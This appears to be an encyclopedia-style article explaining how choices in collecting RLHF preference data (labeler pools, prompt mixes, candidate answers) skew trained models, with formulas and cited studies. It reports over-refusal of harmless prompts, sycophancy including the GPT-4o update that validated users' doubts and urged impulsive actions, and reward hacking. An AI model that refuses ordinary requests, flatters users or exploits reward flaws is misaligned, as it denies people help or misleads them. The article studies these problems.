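# Harmful biases from how human feedback data for RLHF is collected

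## How feedback data is collected, and how a skew in it reaches the model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Chatbot developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as helpfulness or tact. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and training shifts the model towards the kind of answer they picked. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as one part of today's "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The other parts are imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check.

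The judgements come from particular people, who compare particular answers to particular requests. If these people and requests differ systematically from the finished model's users and their requests, the model can acquire a harmful bias, which means that it serves some users or uses worse than others. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among RLHF's open problems and classes it as "tractable".

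### The three steps of RLHF

RLHF begins by collecting comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt (the user's request and any earlier conversation), two or more candidate answers, and the choice of a labeler, the person who judges the answers. The answers usually come from the model being trained or a closely related one. Professional workforces produce most of this data for the best-known models. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, describes a typical purchase, in which the AI company and a vendor agree on detailed written instructions and the vendor delivers weekly batches for about six weeks, with a smaller contract costing around $500,000. Some companies also collect choices from users inside their products. As of 2026, no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it, and the mix of human and AI judgements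 behind the latest models is not publicly known.

The second step fits a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model with a small added layer that turns a prompt x and an answer y into a single score, r(x, y). Training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two scores fixes the chance that one answer beats the other:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

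Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is large when the rejected answer has the higher score. If labelers choose a over b with frequency p, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is log(p / (1 − p)), the log-odds of the choice. The scores don't show who chose or what else they might have seen. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen; sometimes every candidate is wrong.

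In the third step the developer trains the language model itself, called the policy, to produce answers with high scores. A penalty holds it near the reference policy, the version from which training starts, because models trained without one often drift into nonsense that happens to score well. The policy π maximizes

average of r(x, y) − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, and λ is the weight of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives (writing β for λ):

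π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative, trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Its loss comes from rearranging this formula, so a skew in the comparisons reaches a DPO-trained model too.

### The problem as Casper and colleagues stated it

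The entry "Data collection can introduce harmful biases" concerns examples rather than people. Casper and colleagues wrote that examples should ideally follow a distribution similar to that of real use, with extra weight on cases that are difficult for the reward model. They observed that in practice people either chat with a model or write conversations offline without one, and neither method guarantees any particular distribution.

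They discussed the selection of labelers earlier in the paper, in a part on evaluators who may pursue the wrong goals. They noted that labeler pools have differed from the general population, and they classed this problem as tractable too.

The authors call a problem "tractable" if better methodology could reasonably address it within RLHF, and "fundamental" if developers could overcome it only with a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft. For example, they class labelers' careless mistakes as tractable, although no one can eliminate them entirely. Calling a problem tractable therefore doesn't imply that a fix is cheap or that anyone has found one. An appendix gives a reason for each classification, and the only reason given for biases from data collection is that "improved data curation" can address them. The authors class two closely related problems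 as fundamental: the tradeoff between the cost and the quality of feedback, and the inability of a single reward function to represent a diverse society.

Another appendix is more useful for seeing where a bias can enter. The usual formula for feedback has one human H, examples x drawn from the model, and random noise ε:

x ~ π, y = f(H, x, ε)

(Here x is a whole example, such as a pair of conversations, and y is the feedback on it.) Casper and colleagues considered this wrong in several respects and proposed a replacement:

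H_sample, H_feedback ~ ΔH

x ~ s(π, H_sample, c_sample)

y = f(v(π, x), H_feedback, c_feedback)

ΔH is a distribution over people. The person who helps produce the example and the labeler who judges it are both drawn from ΔH, and they may be different people. Each has a context, c, because the same person may judge differently at another time or under other conditions. The sampling process s produces an example from the model, the first person and that person's context, or it may use text from elsewhere without the model. The function v represents what the labeler sees, which can be less than the full situation.

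This formula has no noise term, and much of what the older formula treated as chance now has a cause that a data collector could record or change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that one such cause within c_feedback is sustained strain on labelers, which might lead them to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have no direct evidence of it from RLHF labelers.

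In the corrected model, whoever runs a collection makes three choices, in this order: which prompts to collect, which answers to have compared, and who judges them.

### How training enlarges a small skew

An example with invented numbers illustrates the possible effect of the last of these choices. Suppose the public consists of two equally large groups, and a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y. Members of group A prefer X 70% of the time, and members of group B prefer X 30% of the time. Overall, the public is evenly split between X and Y, and a reward model fitted to a representative pool of labelers would score the two answers equally.

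If 80% of the pool is group A, the pool prefers X with frequency 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The reward gap that fits this is log(0.62 / 0.38), or about 0.49. With λ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, training multiplies the odds of X against Y by exp(0.49 / 0.1), or about 134. The trained policy then gives X about 99% of the time, so group B, which is half of the public, almost never gets the answer it usually prefers.

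The same arithmetic for other pools and penalties gives these results:

| Group A's share of the pool | Pool prefers X | Reward gap | Policy gives X, λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 54% | 0.16 | 54% | 58% | 83% |
| 80% | 62% | 0.49 | 62% | 73% | 99% |

A larger λ weakens the effect, and at λ = 1 the policy reproduces the pool's split. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1. It also proves the general rule behind the table: when a share p of labelers prefers an answer, the best policy under RLHF or DPO gives that answer with probability proportional to π_ref · p^(1/λ). At λ = 0.1, if labelers split 80/20, the policy gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models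 with RLHF* (2024) points out that with no penalty, the policy gives only the majority's answer even when labelers split 51/49.

The amplification would occur even if data collection were faultless. If the whole public preferred X 62% of the time, a representative sample would lead to the same 99%. Slocum and colleagues treat this as a defect of the penalty, to be repaired by controlling diversity separately. Data collection determines which answer benefits. In the example, the skewed pool turned a tie into near-unanimity for X, and a pool with 80% from group B would have done the same for Y.

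The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training stops short of it. A reward model is also fitted to many prompts at once, so it will rarely match the gap on any one of them exactly. The result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy had given X only 1% of the time, the same reward would have raised that to about 57%.

Still, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) found that sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what the user already believes, changed in the direction the theory predicts. The researchers used factual questions in which the user hints at a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on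 roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they sampled more answers, sycophancy rose on the prompts where reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

This is good evidence that a skewed reward leads to skewed behaviour. For the earlier step, from labelers to reward, Shapira and colleagues prove that if the Bradley-Terry model fits the labelers' choices, the reward favours agreement on average exactly when the labelers' average log-odds do. They did not trace the skew in the public reward models back to the people who labeled the data.

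### Why more data does not help, and why the usual test misses the skew

Labelers' random errors do far less damage. A careless labeler errs in both directions, so careless clicks can pull a 62% preference towards 50%, but they do not make Y the preferred answer. Reward models tolerate many such errors. In the experiments of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), models trained with a quarter of their labels randomly corrupted reached an accuracy of 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and those with half corrupted reached 75.7%. Accuracy fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when the labels were entirely random. The skewed pool does harm because it changes which answer wins, not merely because its error is consistent. Systematic calibration errors in the ratings are also consistent, and they had little effect in these experiments.

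Collecting more comparisons from such a pool makes the estimate of its preference more precise but no closer to the public's preference. With 25 independent judgements from the pool in the example, a typical 95% confidence interval for the preference for X runs from about 43% to 81%, which includes the public's true 50%. With 10,000 judgements, it runs from 61% to 63% and no longer includes 50%.

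Survey researchers call this the big data paradox. Vaccination surveys provide examples because their estimates can be checked against official counts. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) examined a survey run through Facebook that received about 250,000 responses a week and overstated how many American adults had received a first dose. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a survey with a median sample of 25,000 had an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a designed survey of about 2,700.

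Labelers who share an employer, a region or a set of instructions may also make similar errors. Adding more of them then reduces random error more slowly, though it does not necessarily shift the average judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 labelers in clusters of 200. If judgements within a cluster correlate at 0.1, the 1,000 labelers provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is an assumption, since no one has measured this correlation among RLHF labelers.

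To check a reward model, developers commonly hold out some of the comparisons, train on the rest, and count how often the model predicts the labelers' choices in the held-out set. This catches a model that has memorized its training data, but it cannot reveal a skew in the collection, because the held-out comparisons come from the same labelers, prompts and candidate answers. In the example, a reward model that puts X ahead predicts 62% of the held-out choices correctly. A model that scored X and Y equally, as the public does, would be right only half the time, and the developer would discard it as the worse of the two.

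Testing the finished policy may not help either. Casper and colleagues note that when people rate the policy's answers, the evaluation relies on human approval just as the training did, so failures in the two will be correlated. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may also mislead when the prompts in RL training, or the answers the policy produces there, differ substantially from those in the benchmark.

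Detecting a skew requires a reference from outside the collected data, as the official vaccine counts were for the surveys. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports a test that isolates one suspect feature of an answer at a time and compares the preference model's choice with that of a human majority. The two disagreed in 39.4% of evaluations. However, the test is only as reliable as its human judges, and a majority drawn from the same kind of people as the original labelers would share their skew.

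## Which prompts are collected

In RLHF, labelers compare answers to one set of prompts, and developers later train the policy on another set, which may overlap with the first. A new model has no users yet, so its developer cannot start by sampling prompts from real use. Developers have instead taken prompts from customers trying out early versions, paid workers, people deliberately attacking the model, and later the users of a finished product.

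### Customers, paid workers and attackers

OpenAI took most of the prompts for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, from requests that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It left out requests from customers' running applications, so the data over-represents people who were experimenting. It also capped each user at 200 prompts, which stopped a few heavy users from dominating but made the data less like actual traffic, in which heavy users count for more. Almost half of the requests (45.6%) asked the model to generate text such as a story, and over 96% of the data was in English.

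Customers rarely gave instructions to the original GPT-3, so labelers wrote prompts for training the first InstructGPT models. They based some of these prompts on uses that people had described when joining the waiting list.

Ouyang and colleagues also trained separate versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, and had labelers compare them with InstructGPT on customers' requests. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model. One reason the researchers give is that public collections favour tasks a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts, though, because the example answers and the training method also differed.

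Anthropic paid workers to start the conversations. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes their two tasks. In the first, workers asked for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful of two answers. In the second, red teaming, they tried to provoke harmful output and chose the more harmful answer. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Attacks therefore made up almost half of that round's data, surely a far larger share than an assistant meets in ordinary use. Later rounds were almost entirely about helpfulness.

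The workers' own habits also shaped the data. At one point, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80% of it. Nobody had asked them to test programming, and the data contains hardly any code. The lack of code did little visible harm. When the researchers applied the same training to models already trained on Python, the larger ones improved slightly on a programming test.

The red-teaming instructions asked workers to choose the more harmful answer. Each chosen answer became part of the next prompt, so the conversations grew steadily more harmful. As a result, the data contained many examples of what to avoid and few of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues recommended that others have workers pick the better answer instead.

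Language models can supply further prompts. Bai and colleagues showed a model about ten good human queries at a time and had it write more. This added 369,000 prompts to the 137,000 from the comparison data for the reinforcement learning step. *Constitutional AI* (2022) reports 140,335 generated attack prompts alongside 42,496 written by people. This method makes it easy to produce many prompts, but the new ones probably resemble the examples, so it does little to add kinds of request that nobody included.

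### How the mix of prompts becomes a bias

Many of Anthropic's early models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained the models too much on harmlessness and too little on helpfulness. A flat refusal scores very well on attack prompts and is easy to learn.

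A calculation with invented numbers shows how the mix alone can do this. Suppose labelers prefer a refusal to a direct answer on 95% of attack prompts and on 5% of ordinary ones. If attacks make up 80% of the data, refusals win this share of all comparisons:

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

A reward model that cannot tell the two kinds of prompt apart learns a single reward gap for both, log(0.77 / 0.23), or about +1.2 in favour of refusing. Now suppose that in real use only 5% of prompts are attacks. With that mix, refusals would win far less often:

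0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

The gap would then be about −2.3, so its sign would flip even though every labeler judged correctly in both cases. At λ = 0.1, a gap of +1.2 turns a reference policy that refuses 1% of requests into one that refuses more than 99.9% of them, including ordinary ones.

A developer who knows both mixes can correct for the difference by multiplying the loss on each comparison by a weight:

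weight = share of this kind of prompt in deployment / share in the data

Under importance weighting, attack prompts get a weight of 0.05 / 0.80 = 0.0625, and ordinary prompts get 0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75. The weighted share of refusals that win is 0.80 × 0.0625 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 4.75 × 0.05, which is again 9.5%.

The correction reduces the effective sample size. Most of the influence now rests on the few ordinary prompts, and by the usual formula, 1,000 comparisons with these weights carry about as much information as 221 without them. Weighting also cannot make up for prompts that nobody collected, because there are no comparisons to weight. It doesn't help the reward model distinguish attacks from ordinary prompts either. The gap is −2.3 for every prompt, so the model now scores answering above refusing on attack prompts as well, although labelers wanted a refusal on 95% of them.

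A reward model that perfectly separates attacks from ordinary prompts would learn a gap of +2.9 on attacks and −2.9 on ordinary prompts, whatever the mix, if it were trained on enough of both. Real reward models separate them only partly. Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness data to all red-teaming data, with the total held at 42,000 comparisons. Models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions. Raising the weight of the red-teaming loss tenfold lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in the 52-billion-parameter model.

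### Over-refusal in finished models

A larger dataset may not solve the problem if a reward model separates safe from unsafe prompts by the wrong features. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) audited Anthropic's dataset and trained three base models on it. The models learned to refuse more unsafe prompts, but they also refused safe ones, including questions about demographic groups. The paper attributes the refusals of safe prompts to keywords that are over-represented in the harmlessness part of the data. For example, if most prompts that mention a religion are attacks, a model can learn to treat the religion's name as a sign of an attack.

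Newer models show similar behaviour. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with publicly downloadable weights. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in a collection about social groups, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who had only said they were proud to be Jewish.

On a separate set of harmless prompts that look risky, refusal rates ran from 0.26% to 40.70% and had almost no correlation with how often the models complied with harmful requests (r = −0.03). Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of harmless prompts and produced harmful output for 0.16% of harmful ones, so a model can be safe without over-refusing. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found no significant correlation across 72 models, which refused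 11.9% of harmless instructions on average. Within families of generally safe models, however, the more cautious versions tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

*RefusalBench* (2026) compared how the strongest commercial models refused biology prompts of differing risk. Kimi K2.6 refused most often of the models tested but barely distinguished dangerous requests from legitimate ones. Grok 4.20 distinguished them better than Claude Opus 4.7 did and refused about half as often.

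The audits of finished models fit the account above, in which the damage comes from failing to tell contexts apart. But they examine the models' behaviour, not the feedback data, so they don't show how much of the damage began with the choice of prompts.

### Unfamiliar and difficult prompts

The prompts used in reinforcement learning may differ from those the reward model was trained on. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested reward models trained on such out-of-distribution prompts, along with others that were mismatched with the policy. These models scored well on the benchmark and were good at picking the best of several finished answers. But when the researchers used them to train a policy with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the results lagged behind. The experiment grouped the two kinds of mismatch together, so the effect of the prompts alone is unclear.

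Adding prompts does not necessarily help. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) reports no improvement after adding five million new prompts to an original million. On about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the policy's answer above a reference answer that was supposed to be hard to beat. Manual inspection showed that many of these answers were worse than the reference and had exploited flaws in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking.

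To fix this, they kept only the 10% of prompts with the lowest scores and added those to the original million. Combined with a schedule that put mathematics and coding first, this worked better than training on the original prompts. It also deliberately made the mix less like real use. Casper and colleagues asked for prompts that resemble real use and also give extra weight to difficult cases, but these goals can conflict. One way to reconcile them is to choose difficult prompts within each kind of request while keeping the kinds in proportion. Shen and colleagues did part of this by adjusting scores within each domain before selecting prompts.

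### What people ask when told what to discuss

Paid workers write what the instructions suggest, and Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. In late 2023, they recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The researchers asked each participant for six conversations: two about anything, two about something that mattered to them or reflected their values, and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale.

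Software grouped the opening messages into 22 topics, leaving 30% unassigned. The instructions strongly affected which topics participants raised. They brought up abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict when asked to discuss something controversial, relationships and religion when asked about values, and recipes and travel when free to choose the subject. Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the instructions.

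Participants' identity was a weaker predictor of topic. Kirk and colleagues estimated how gender, age, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of choosing each topic. Only 11% of the coefficients were significant at the 99% level, though that is more than the 1% expected by chance. Older people talked more about elections and travel, for instance, and US participants asked about abortion more than those from any other region. A developer who lacks conversations on some subject will probably get them faster by asking for them than by recruiting different people. Recruitment matters more for the judgements, which differed between people even when the prompts were nearly identical.

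Model rankings also depended on the type of conversation. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. PRISM's overall ranking differed from that of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare models. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in Arena, and some open models did better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that Arena's many coding and practical tasks may explain part of the difference, but the two projects also had different participants and incentives.

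### Side effects of a general-purpose dataset

The makers of most public preference datasets wanted to improve general helpfulness and did not choose prompts with stereotypes or factual accuracy in mind. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters on about 100,000 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset. They tested each model before this training, after training it to imitate the chosen answers, and after reinforcement learning or DPO.

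The models became better at recognizing immoral actions. But stereotypical bias, measured as the share of prejudiced statements that a model agreed with, rose by 150% on average, and accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%. Both of these changes came mostly from the imitation step, before any reward model was used. Li and colleagues suspect that the models learned to agree with users from the helpfulness conversations. They expect larger models to behave similarly but did not test any.

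To trace the changes back to the data, they used influence functions, which estimate what would happen to a model if one training example counted slightly more, without retraining it:

influence = −∇L(test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(training example)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. A negative value means that extra weight on the training example would lower the loss on the test example. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so the researchers used an approximation. They built the test examples from each model's answers before and after a training step, then reversed and rescaled the results. A training example with a high score pushed the model in the direction it actually moved.

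This method scores each prompt, its two answers and the labeler's choice as a unit, so it does not separate the effect of prompts from that of labels. In one example that the researchers identified as likely to increase bias, a user asks whether blonde people are really dumb. The chosen answer begins with the claim that some stereotypes are well-founded, and the rejected one is hardly better. The problem could be the question, the two answers or the labeler's choice between them. Telling these apart would require varying one while holding the others fixed.

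### Feedback from a product's own users

Once a product has users, they can rate answers to real requests. But most developers cannot make users rate answers, so the ratings come only from those who choose to. Suppose that conversations about personal advice and about debugging code are equally common, and that users rate 4% of answers in the first kind and 1% in the second. Advice then makes up 80% of the ratings. The company can correct this by weighting the ratings, because it sees all of its traffic. Bias is harder to correct if, within each kind of conversation, people who enjoy agreement rate answers more often than people who find it irritating.

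OpenAI had trouble with such feedback in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, made it markedly more sycophantic. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

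OpenAI named other possible causes besides the ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and in OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, and OpenAI wrote that it was "likely amplifying the shift", but gave no figure for how much of the shift came from ratings. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

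The episode is therefore good evidence that product feedback can push a model towards flattery, but it doesn't show how much the ratings contributed in this case. It also doesn't show that self-selection was the cause, since users in general may like agreement in the moment. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on the same thumbs ratings, so it was not a good way to detect the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

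OpenAI also acknowledged that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year before. Weighting prompts by the previous year's traffic would therefore have given those conversations too little influence.

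## Which answers are put up for comparison

For every prompt, the data collector also chooses which answers the labeler sees. Collectors usually sample several answers from one language model, or one from each of several models. They draw each sample independently of the others. If all the samples take the same approach to a request, the labeler's choice doesn't show whether they would have preferred a different approach.

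*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If the model almost never gives the religious reply by default, the dataset will rarely contain a comparison of the two, however many religious people label it.

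### What independent samples leave out

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared the answers people choose with the answers models give. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help, and picked one of four answers. The researchers prepared three of these by hand, one balanced and two at opposite ends of a scale of values. The fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B, and the main analysis excludes cases where people chose it.

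The analysis used two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, which emphasize religion and inherited beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasize reason and social change. The second runs from survival values, which prioritize economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritize individual autonomy. On each scale, a choice scored 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, 0.5 if balanced, and 1 if secular-rational or self-expressive. People's average scores clustered around the middle in all five countries, but a substantial share of people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

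The researchers then had 21 leading models answer the same prompts freely. GPT-4o judged where each answer stood relative to the balanced one, a task on which it had been 80–91% accurate with the hand-prepared answers. In English, all 21 models scored almost exclusively on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of the people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring model on each. This figure compares average leanings, not how many of the models' answers people would like. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

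In 60–80% of cases, four samples from a model included no traditional answer or no survival answer. Averaged across models, 15% of the four-answer sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. The 15% average implies that traditional answers were missing from about 85% of sets, which is above the 60–80% range. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word, varies the wording of answers more than their values and did not reliably help.

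### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which drawing one kind of answer makes a second answer of that kind less likely. They prompt a model once for four responses representing "diverse values". The model writes all four in a single output, so each later answer can differ from the earlier ones.

Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60% of sets, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the prompt does not name any particular values. The models could evidently write such answers but usually did not by default. About half of the sets still lacked an answer reflecting survival values.

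To see whether this helps training, the researchers paired the opening prompts of the PRISM conversations with three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from a single Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and answers from the same Llama model using negatively correlated sampling. They used each set to try to steer two Llama models towards each of the four values in turn, through examples in the prompt, imitation of the chosen answers, DPO, and the reinforcement learning method GRPO.

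They then counted how often a fine-tuned model's answer expressed the value more strongly than the original model's. With independent samples, this happened about half the time, no better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 models. With negatively correlated samples, it happened about 70–90% of the time. The improvement extended to secular-rational and self-expression values. Independent samples express these values all the time, so a set of four gives the model no contrast to learn from.

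In these training experiments, a GPT-4o judge rather than a person picked the preferred answers and scored the results. On 120 hand-labeled comparisons, its choices matched the labels 85.8% of the time on the first scale and 78.3% on the second. The experiments are a fair test of the candidate sets because the judge was the same throughout. They show that a model can learn a consistent preference from the more varied sets, but not how satisfied real users would be. They also simulate labelers who all want the same thing.

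The researchers then used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers in the same five countries. Of these comparisons, 66% are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four answers came from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth was Llama's default. At least ten people compared answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can use the data to measure how much people disagree about the same answers.

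### How the mix of candidates changes the reward

Even if every kind of answer appears and the labelers are honest and represent the public perfectly, the reward still depends on how often each answer appears.

Take a single prompt. Let μ(y) be the share of candidates that are answer y, and let p(x beats y) be the share of people who prefer x to y. With unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the Bradley-Terry fit minimizes

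L(r) = −Σ_x Σ_y μ(x) μ(y) p(x beats y) log σ(r(x) − r(y))

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each score r(x) is zero. Dividing that derivative by μ(x) gives the first-order condition:

Σ_y μ(y) [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x beats y)] = 0

Moving the second term to the other side gives

BC(x) = Σ_y μ(y) p(x beats y) = Σ_y μ(y) σ(r(x) − r(y))

Here an answer ties with itself, so p(x beats x) = 1/2. BC(x) is the Borda score, the chance that x beats a randomly drawn candidate. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the Borda score for every answer, so the answer with the higher score always gets the higher reward. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give this proof and trace the identity behind it to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. In *Understanding Hidden Context in Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell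 concluded that when labelers disagree, RLHF combines their preferences by Borda count, an old voting rule.

For example, suppose 60% of people rank three answers a, b, c in that order, and the other 40% rank them b, c, a.

| Answer | Beats a | Beats b | Beats c | BC, equal sampling | BC, μ = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.567 | 0.555 |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.633 | 0.505 |
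| c | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.230 |

Answer b scores higher than a when all three answers are sampled equally, but a scores higher than b when c is rare, even though people's preferences are the same in both cases. Everyone prefers b to c, so each comparison with c raises b's score, and there are fewer of these comparisons when c is rare. Solving for the scores puts b ahead by 0.31 in the first case and a ahead by 0.21 in the second. At λ = 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of b against a by about 21 in the first case and the odds of a against b by about 8 in the second.

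A majority prefers answer a to each alternative, but 40% of people like it least, while answer b is nobody's last choice. Choosing between the majority favourite and the compromise is a value judgement, and here whoever set up the sampling made it, probably without knowing.

Language models make such accidents likely because they often produce one answer in many wordings, and every paraphrase adds to that answer's share of the candidates. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each candidate by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Paraphrases then split the weight, so adding a near-copy provably changes the fitted rewards little. A developer still has to decide how to measure closeness.

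Some developers instead reduce several labelers' choices on each pair to a majority vote before fitting. In the example, answer a then wins under either mix, but the vote discards the choices of the 40% who disagree.

Real reward models use one set of parameters to score all answers, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this can make matters worse. A reward model that is linear in fixed features can rank one answer below another even when every labeler prefers the first, because the comparisons that make up most of the data determine the fit.

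### Distortion and Nash learning

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much the average user can lose. They assume that each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). In this formula β measures how sharply choices follow utilities and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. A method's distortion is the worst-case value, with unlimited data, of

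average utility of the best allowed policy / average utility of the trained policy

The allowed policies are those within a set KL divergence of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 would be perfect.

They compared RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't give each answer a single score. It estimates the probability that one answer beats the other in each pair, and looks for a policy whose answers no other allowed policy can beat more than half the time. In practice, the policy is trained against versions of itself.

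| Method | Distortion with no limit on drift | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at least about β, at most of order β² | at least exponential in β |
| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |
| Best possible from one comparison per person | about β/2 | about β/2 |

The distortion for Nash learning is exactly (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). If people choose their favourite answer over their least favourite 99% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34. Some loss is unavoidable because a comparison does not show how strongly a person cares.

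The exponential result for RLHF comes from a construction with three answers. The numbers below are an illustration of it at β = 4.6:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for a 5% minority | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the 95% majority | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Share of candidates | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| How often it beats c | 5.0% | 5.9% | – |
| Share in the reference policy | almost 50% | almost 50% | almost 0% |

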